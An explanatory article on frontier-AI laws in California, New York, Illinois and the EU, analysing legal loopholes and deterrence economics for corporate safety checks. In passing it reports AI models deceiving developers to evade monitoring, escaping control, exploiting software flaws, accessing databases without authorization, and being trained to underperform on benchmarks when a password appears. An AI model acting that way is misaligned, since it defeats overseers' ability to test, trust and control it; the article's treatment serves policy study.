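# Can regulation stop companies from circumventing safety checks and disclosure rules for AI software?

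## What the laws require AI companies to check and disclose

Laws on frontier AI govern the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted one since 2024. The American laws require developers to write down how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their test results, and report serious incidents to a public authority, but they set no safety standard that models must meet. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, and the European regulator can test models itself.

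It is unclear whether such laws can stop companies from circumventing them. A legislature can order a check, but the company holds the model, the test results and most of the expertise. Testing takes staff and time, and an unwelcome result can delay a release while competitors go ahead. A company may therefore gain by testing less than the law intends, or by publishing only its favorable results.

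The question has also become more urgent. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and have gotten into outside databases without authorization, risks that were hypothetical when California passed its law a year earlier. European regulators gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

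### Terms

To illustrate the terms, suppose a company plans to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The company's safety framework is the published document that sets out how it will assess its models' risks and what it will do at each level of risk. It would include the promise to run the weapons test before release and the safeguards the company will add if the score passes a certain level. (The American statutes call this a "frontier AI framework.") The system card is the report the company publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards, so it would include the score. A transparency requirement is a legal duty to publish or report information about a system, its risks or its failures, such as a duty to post that score on the company's website.

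Verification means checking, by test, inspection or proof, that a system or a company's statement about it meets a stated requirement. For example, a government laboratory verifies a system card when it reruns the weapons test on the released model and compares its score with the one in the card. A third-party audit is an examination by a body outside the company, regardless of who chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor might only check the company's records to see whether the weapons test took place before the release date, without testing the model.

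Circumvention is any conduct, lawful or not, that defeats the purpose of a requirement. It includes evasion, which breaks the law, and avoidance, which stays within the letter of the law. A company that invents its score is evading the law, while one that trains its model with slightly less computing power than the amount at which the law begins to apply is avoiding it.

That amount, called the compute threshold, is 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in all three states. An operation is a single arithmetic step on whole or decimal numbers. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A company that trains, or sets out to train, a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier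 developer." Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

### The main laws as of December 2026

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
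| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; yearly third-party audit | Auditor hired by the developer; state emergency management agency; Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
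| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU; further duties for models with "systemic risk," presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; for systemic risk also testing, mitigation and incident reports | AI Office of the European Commission, which can evaluate models itself | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |
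| EU Code of Practice | Providers that choose to sign | Detailed commitments for meeting the Act's duties | AI Office | None of its own; the Commission considers commitments when it sets a fine | July 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Expertise, independence, yearly report | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
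| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law | Registration, independence, signed reports | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | January 1, 2029 |

### California's SB 53

California's law came first, and the other two states copied much of its text. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 on September 29. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives these dates, and the legislature's staff describe the same sequence. Committee analysts at the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, and said it relied on transparency to ensure safety.

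California's SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that accumulates over thousands of small incidents, even if the total exceeds these thresholds.

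A large frontier developer must write, publish, and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of third parties to assess risk, its security against theft of the model, and the risks of using the model inside the company. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

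Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers' reports are brief and cover the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement, so a company that already published system cards may have had little new to write.

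Developers report some information only to the state. A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, as well as death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must report the incident to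 the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will see anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redaction and keep the original for five years.

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

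### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 responds to what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting for better evidence leaves society exposed. The legislature let companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the relevant expertise, but required them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and policymakers can use what they learn from the disclosures to write better rules later. The working group that Newsom convened called this approach "trust but verify."

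SB 53 turns a company's framework into something like regulation by requiring the company to comply with it. Before the law, a framework was a voluntary promise. Suppose the imaginary company promises in its framework to run its weapons test, then releases a model without running it. The Attorney General can sue over the broken promise without having to prove that the model was dangerous. If the company had left the test out of its framework, the same release might not have broken any rule.

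The "verify" half is less developed. SB 53 creates no inspectorate and no audit, and gives no agency a specific power to test a model. A framework has to describe the company's approach to using third-party assessors, which is weaker than a duty to hire any. The state relies on the documents it receives, on reports from employees and the public, and on the threat of a lawsuit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are favorable to the law, and they too conclude that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. (They are fairly close to their subject. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined the AI developer Anthropic.)

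From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." It must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a given model or company falls under the law. The main criterion is currently how much computing power went into training, which usually only the developer knows.

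### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that replaced it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 nearly word for word in its definitions and in what frameworks and transparency reports must contain. Most of the differences concern what happens after a company publishes these documents.

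Incident reports are due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by postponing its conclusion. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services administers the law, and large developers share its costs. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, naming their main owners and a contact person. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could tighten its disclosure rules without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such general power.

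Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section obliges a company to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether the company followed it. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant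 technical expertise. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the outcome, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor states in the report whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, assesses the company's internal controls, and discloses conflicts of interest. A lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

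The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and some duties begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The framework and audit duties begin in 2028. The disclosure statement starts in 2027, and the statute sets no later date for the 72-hour incident reports. No Illinois audit will therefore exist before 2028, and there is no evidence yet on how such audits will turn out.

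### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is much broader than the state laws, and only its rules for general-purpose AI models resemble them. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

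Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or their equivalents. Their providers must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations (*GPAI models*, an unofficial guide, quotes the relevant articles). That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and it applies regardless of the company's revenue. Unlike SB 53, the Act requires these providers to mitigate risks whether or not they have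 promised to.

The Act's language is general. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and providers can either sign and use the Code to demonstrate compliance or show compliance some other way. For systemic-risk models, signatories commit to writing a safety framework and to giving a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules. This is much like California's approach, except that the regulator gets the fuller document and the public may get only a summary.

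The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The AI Office may now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports this work (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the same announcement, the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems will apply later, from December 2027 and August 2028. Those delays don't affect the rules for general-purpose models.

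The European Commission's *Article 101* makes obstructing a check an offense in itself. A provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so actual fines may be lower. California's maximum is much smaller, at $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

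### California's rules for auditors

An audit is worth little if the auditor is incompetent or beholden to the company. In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires AI companies to hire one.

SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations," auditors that the state has recognized as expert in assessing AI risks. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for recognizing them and procedures for revoking recognition. The agency must consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest, and independence from the company under assessment. These organizations may accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one. Developers may still have some incentive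 to do so, because if someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit or take on an audit where a financial or business relationship would impair their objectivity. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate and remove auditors from the registry.

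The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the nation's first law of its kind, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia. The two laws look like preparation for a later mandate. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit."

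### The federal position

Congress has not passed a federal version of the state laws. According to WilmerHale, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington at the end of September 2026 and endorsed an approach that favors industry self-regulation over government oversight. Under pure self-regulation, safety frameworks would be voluntary again.

The governors who signed the state laws say they would prefer national rules. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed California's auditor bills (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many of them were captive to special interests, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI supports the nearly identical state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard,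 an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

The state laws already allow federal law to replace state requirements. California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty. Illinois allows a similar substitution for its Act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires, or stricter. California's SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and that provision sets no minimum for what the federal law must contain.

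## Legal analysis: where the text of the laws leaves room

A company that wants to do less than these laws intend can break them (evasion) or work around them (avoidance). Evasion is mainly a problem of enforcement. If a developer reports a false figure for its training compute, it has already broken the law, and the regulator has to discover and prove it. Avoidance is a drafting problem, because a developer that stops training just short of the threshold has committed no violation for an inspector to find.

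Companies can't always tell in advance whether they are legally avoiding a rule or illegally evading it, because that depends on how a court will read the law. Legal scholars call conduct in this grey zone "avoision." In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for opportunities for avoision in the EU AI Act. They included a maneuver only if it complied with the letter of the Act, worked against its purpose, and made economic sense for the company.

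A search like this can reveal an opening, but not whether any company uses it. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the Act, which was still new, so they argue largely from precedents elsewhere. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that didn't count as genetically modified. Such precedents make it plausible that some AI companies will look for similar routes, but we can't tell from them how many will.

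How well a literal defense works also depends on the court. In the EU, lawyers interpret legislation by its wording, context and purpose, and they favor readings that give a provision practical effect (*effet utile*). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to one part of the Code. California's SB 53, in the copy that AGORA hosts, requires a liberal reading that carries out the law's purposes. Such principles help most against literal defenses that rely on vague terms. A judge can decide that "research" excludes product development, but can hardly read a threshold of 10^26 to cover 9 × 10^25.

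### Openings in the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues sort the maneuvers by whether they target the Act's scope, exemptions, or categories. A company outside the scope has no duties under the Act. One that qualifies for an exemption avoids some or all of the duties, and one in a less strict category has lighter duties.

The Act covers systems run from abroad if their output is used in the EU. Suppose an American firm uses its software to score job applicants for a French employer, then has an employee in Ohio read each score and email the employer a recommendation in her own words. The firm can argue that only a human's opinion reached France, even if she nearly always follows the score. The Act's preamble mentions preventing circumvention and covers output "intended to be used" in the EU, but Yew and colleagues think the human step still leaves room for dispute. They recommend clarifying that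 adding such a human "veneer" doesn't take a system out of scope. A clause covering any decision about a person in the EU that relies substantially on an AI system's output would probably be enough.

The Commission has already taken this position on a related question. The Act exempts some systems from its high-risk rules if they only do preparatory work for a human. Under its draft guidelines from May 2026, a system that gives the human a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" and doesn't qualify for the exemption (summarized in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

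The Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from drawing up technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. But it doesn't define a free and open-source license, so a company could claim the exemption while restricting what others may do with the model, which critics call "open-washing." A few weeks after Yew and colleagues presented their paper, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) closed much of this loophole. A license no longer qualifies if, for example, it forbids commercial use or requires a separate license above a certain number of users. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A company could still openly license a model that needs hardware so expensive that hardly anyone else can run it. Yew and colleagues suggest technical standards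 that specify exactly what a company has to release, and how.

The Act treats AI for education as high-risk, with stricter rules than those for general-purpose models. To avoid the stricter rules, a company could market its tutoring software as a general-purpose assistant that is also useful in schools. But the May 2026 draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. This gives the provider a reason to exclude schools in its terms of use while still selling to them. A school that used the software anyway might take on the provider's duties, since it would have changed the intended purpose. To prevent this, the definition of intended purpose would have to include uses the provider knows about, even if its terms exclude them.

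### Compute and revenue thresholds

A numerical threshold leaves little to interpret, so companies have leeway mainly in what they must count toward it. The European Commission counts the compute used for training and for generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model). It doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a company could lower its total by publishing the synthetic data.

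It also leaves out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. A company could use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a parent, distill it into a model that takes 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and release only the small one, which falls below the EU threshold. Yew and colleagues anticipated this and point to distilled models that perform nearly as well as their peers on relevant benchmarks. Counting some of the parent's compute would close this loophole, but a company that distills someone else's model might not know how much compute the parent used.

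Providers may also use any estimation method that in their best judgment is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Deliberately reporting too low a figure would be evasion, but a regulator would struggle to show wrongdoing if the company had picked the method with the lowest result from several defensible ones.

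The European Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, so the company may already have sold the model for months without having to meet them. California's SB 53 has no rule on synthetic data or distillation, and no official can extend the law to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

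SB 53 may also let companies avoid its requirements by dividing a model's training between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 4 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, and arguably neither company meets that definition. The Act combines the revenue of companies under common control, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't combine their compute. If the two companies were subsidiaries of the same parent, a court reading the law liberally would probably disregard the split. Two independent companies would have a better case. A definition that counted all the compute used to train a model, whoever supplied it, would remove the ambiguity, but it would also cover companies that only fine-tune someone else's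 model.

EU law handles this case better. The first company used far more than 10^25 operations, so it has the systemic-risk duties anyway. The second also counts as a provider, because the European Commission treats anyone who modifies another company's model using more than a third of the original training compute as a provider, and this company used half. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and most fine-tuning falls well below that threshold.

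The American revenue threshold of $500 million does not count investment. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars, train a model above 10^26 operations, and still have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also pass the threshold up to a year before it counts as large. SB 53 gives smaller frontier developers some duties, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. Adding a threshold for training spending alongside the revenue threshold would cover the well-funded laboratory, and deleting the word "large" from the penalty clause would cover the smaller developers.

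### New and modified models

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a model is new or "substantially modified," and it doesn't define that phrase. Instead, a large developer's framework has to describe how the company decides when a modification is big enough to require disclosure. A company could set a high threshold and release a series of upgrades that each fall just below it, without publishing another report. A fixed trigger, such as a set amount of additional compute or a set gain on dangerous-capability tests since the last report, would prevent this.

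In the EU, by contrast, the Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the compute test for a new model applies only when a company other than the original provider modifies the model. The original provider must keep its documentation current and assess systemic risks continuously whether or not the model is new, so it can't avoid these duties by calling an upgrade minor.

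However, the broad definition creates a different loophole. Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, and the Commission applies this extension to a model's entire lifecycle. Under a literal reading, a company that released a model in June 2025 could keep training it, sell a much more capable version in 2026, and still have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could close this loophole by ending the extension once the added training exceeds a third of the original, the threshold it already uses for other companies.

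### A worked example

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, 5% below the California threshold. It releases the model in California and the EU and plans no further training. In California the company isn't a frontier developer, so it has no duties under SB 53. In the EU the model's training used more than nine times the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties.

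A year later the company adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. The added compute counts in California, so the company is now a large frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework and, by the time it releases the upgrade, a transparency report. In the EU it still has the same model and the same duties, so it updates its documentation and reassesses the risks.

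If the company had intended the extra training all along, it would have been a frontier developer from the beginning, and its first release would have been a violation. The Attorney General would have to prove that intention, presumably from internal planning documents. If the company then adds another 5 × 10^24 operations, whether it owes California a second report depends on the criteria in its own framework.

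The example also applies to the EU threshold, at a tenth of the scale. With 9.5 × 10^24 operations, the company has no systemic-risk duties yet, but the Commission expects it to monitor its compute closely. Another 10^24 operations would make it exceed the threshold. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that this will happen, which may be before the extra training starts. The California law doesn't apply at this scale.

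### Research and internal use

The company might also keep its largest model internal, use it to distill a smaller one, and sell only the smaller one. SB 53 covers part of this, since the company is a frontier developer even if it never releases the large model, and its framework must address internal use. But the small model isn't a frontier model, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it. The state receives summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but the number of assessments depends largely on what the company promises in its framework.

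SB 53's definition of deployment also leaves some room, because it excludes giving a model to outsiders for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. A company could give a hundred business customers early access, call the program an evaluation, and postpone its transparency report. Limiting the number of users or the length of such a program would make this harder.

The EU AI Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development," and Yew and colleagues note that this exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. The unreleased parent model in the example seems to fit that description, though the company could reply that training new models is research.

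Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, along with the objections to them. He calls the research exemption particularly complex. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, written after an unreleased OpenAI model took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover in-house models. Lawmakers could settle much of the dispute by ending the research exemption for a model once a company uses it to build or run its commercial products.

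### Safety methods as an argument against regulation

Companies can also try to influence what the law requires. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use technical safety methods to do this. Building on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, they distinguish methods that help a company avoid existing law from methods that help it change future law. Encryption can help a company avoid existing law, because the company can argue that encrypted data is no longer personal data, so privacy law doesn't apply to it. Such methods, including encryption, may also protect users, and Yew and Judge don't claim otherwise.

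Yew and Judge's main example of influence on future law is the testing of AI models. In 2023 OpenAI described the science of evaluating AI risks as "nascent" and urged governments to help develop it. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, that the immaturity of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Yet both companies rely on evaluations in their voluntary frameworks, and Anthropic describes them in its own as providing "strong evidence" about a model's abilities. Yew and Judge argue that companies present the science as rigorous enough to justify self-regulation but too immature to support binding rules, while the research the companies fund keeps attention on improving the science.

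The companies are probably right that tests are still immature. The Commission, which enforces binding rules, largely agrees, and plans to take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first produce inconsistent results. This is a good reason not to write a particular test or passing score into law, but a poor one for opposing incident reports or the publication of test results, since outsiders have more need to see the results when the tests are unreliable.

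Amodei's wording fits the narrow conclusion, and OpenAI supports the state transparency laws. This counts against the idea that companies use the argument to resist all oversight, though a company might also support a light law to prevent a stricter one. We can't tell from their statements which motive is stronger. Better evidence would be whether companies accept stricter rules as the tests improve or find new reasons to object.

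### The case for flexible wording

Much of the wording suggested above would make the laws more precise, and precise rules go out of date. The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The threshold once picked out a few leading models, but it may soon cover many ordinary ones while missing efficient small models with similar abilities.

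Precise rules also encourage companies to do only what is listed. If a law listed five tests for biological weapons risk, a company could run those five and stop, even after researchers had found another danger. Under a general duty to assess and mitigate risk, the company couldn't use the list to justify stopping. Yew and colleagues add that loopholes may be unavoidable in written law, and that exploiting them sometimes leads to useful innovation.

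Flexible wording has a weakness too, because the company interprets it first. For instance, defining advanced models by their capabilities would stay relevant longer than counting operations, but developers run most of the capability tests. They could choose benchmarks on which a model looks weak, or train it to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to perform differently on a benchmark when the prompt contained a password. A regulator would need its own experts and access to the model to catch this.

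The EU combines a numerical threshold that companies can plan around with a more flexible standard. The Commission can designate models below the threshold if they have "high-impact capabilities," a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

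## Economic models: when skipping a check pays

Even a law without gaps works only if companies obey it. Economists usually treat obedience as a financial decision in which a company compares what it saves by skipping a required check with what it expects to lose. Their models are simple, and they conflict over whether higher fines reduce violations and whether competition makes companies less careful, mostly because they rest on different assumptions.

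### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect more from the offense than from any other use of their time and money. Someone who gains Y from an offense and faces a punishment f with probability p has an expected utility of pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the value that person puts on a sum of money. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to Y − pf. What the company gains by skipping a check is the cost of the check, so it complies when

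cost of the check < detection probability × total penalty.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would save $100 million by skipping a test for dangerous capabilities, mostly by releasing its model sooner. The developer takes in about $960 million a week, so a week's delay would cost roughly $100 million if it permanently lost a tenth of that week's revenue.

California can fine this company up to $1 million per violation. Even if it were certain to be caught, the company would still gain $99 million from a single violation. The fines would exceed the $100 million saving only if a court counted more than 100 separate violations. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion. The saving is about 6.7% of that, so complying is cheaper once the probability of detection exceeds about 6.7%. This assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If it imposed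 a tenth of that, the probability would have to exceed about 67%.

Deterrence here depends only on the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, so a 7% chance of losing $1.5 billion deters as well as a 70% chance of losing $150 million. Catching offenders costs the public money, while a fine moves money from the offender to the state. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those severely. A low cap on fines rules this policy out, so the regulator can only try to catch more offenders, and under California's cap even catching all of them would not be enough to deter them.

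An inspection also doesn't guarantee detection. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a deficiency in a control it examines. The chance of catching any one deficiency is then 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. Either figure would be high enough to deter the developer under the maximum EU fine. But the three-year figure is correct only if the audits are independent, and a method that can't find a certain kind of deficiency in the first year probably won't find it in the third.

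### Reputation, liability and market access

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defines a company's total penalty as F + L, where F is the fine and L is its other losses. For an AI developer, L could include revenue from customers who leave after a scandal and sales missed while a regulator keeps its model off the market.

If exposure cost the developer $1 billion in these ways, about a 10% chance of detection would deter it even in California. The $1 million fine would add almost nothing. The deterrent effect of California's law therefore depends mainly on whether exposure would do the developer much harm, which is hard to know in advance. Customers might leave a company that had hidden a dangerous test result, but few would probably care about a late incident report. California also keeps those reports confidential, so customers might never hear of a violation.

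Losing access to a market could cost more than any of the fines. If a market brings in $10 billion a year, a three-month exclusion costs $2.5 billion in revenue. The threat of exclusion deters a company only if the company believes the regulator would carry it out, even against a product that many local businesses rely on.

Because liability depends on accidents, it can give a company a reason to run the test even if no regulator is watching. Suppose the test would let the company reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. Running it then saves $50 million in expected damages, which is half the cost of the test. The expected penalty has to cover only the other half, so under the maximum EU fine the required chance of detection falls from 6.7% to 3.3%.

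Liability works only if the company can pay and victims can prove that the model caused the harm. A company worth $20 billion can't lose more than $20 billion, whether the accident does $20 billion in damage or $1 trillion. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest catastrophes, which are a main concern of the frontier AI laws.

### The inspection game

The deterrence condition uses a fixed probability of detection. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objects that police and regulators respond to what others do, inspecting more when they expect violations and less when they don't. He calls ignoring this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy," after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

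The alternative is to model the company and the regulator as players in an inspection game. Suppose again that skipping the test saves the company $100 million and that the penalty is $1.5 billion. An inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always reveals a violation, and the regulator values catching a violation at $20 million. The table gives the payoffs in millions of dollars. The company's payoff is zero if it runs the test, and the regulator's is zero if it does not inspect.

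| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs the test | Company 0, regulator −2 | Company 0, regulator 0 |
| Company skips the test | Company −1,400, regulator +18 | Company +100, regulator 0 |

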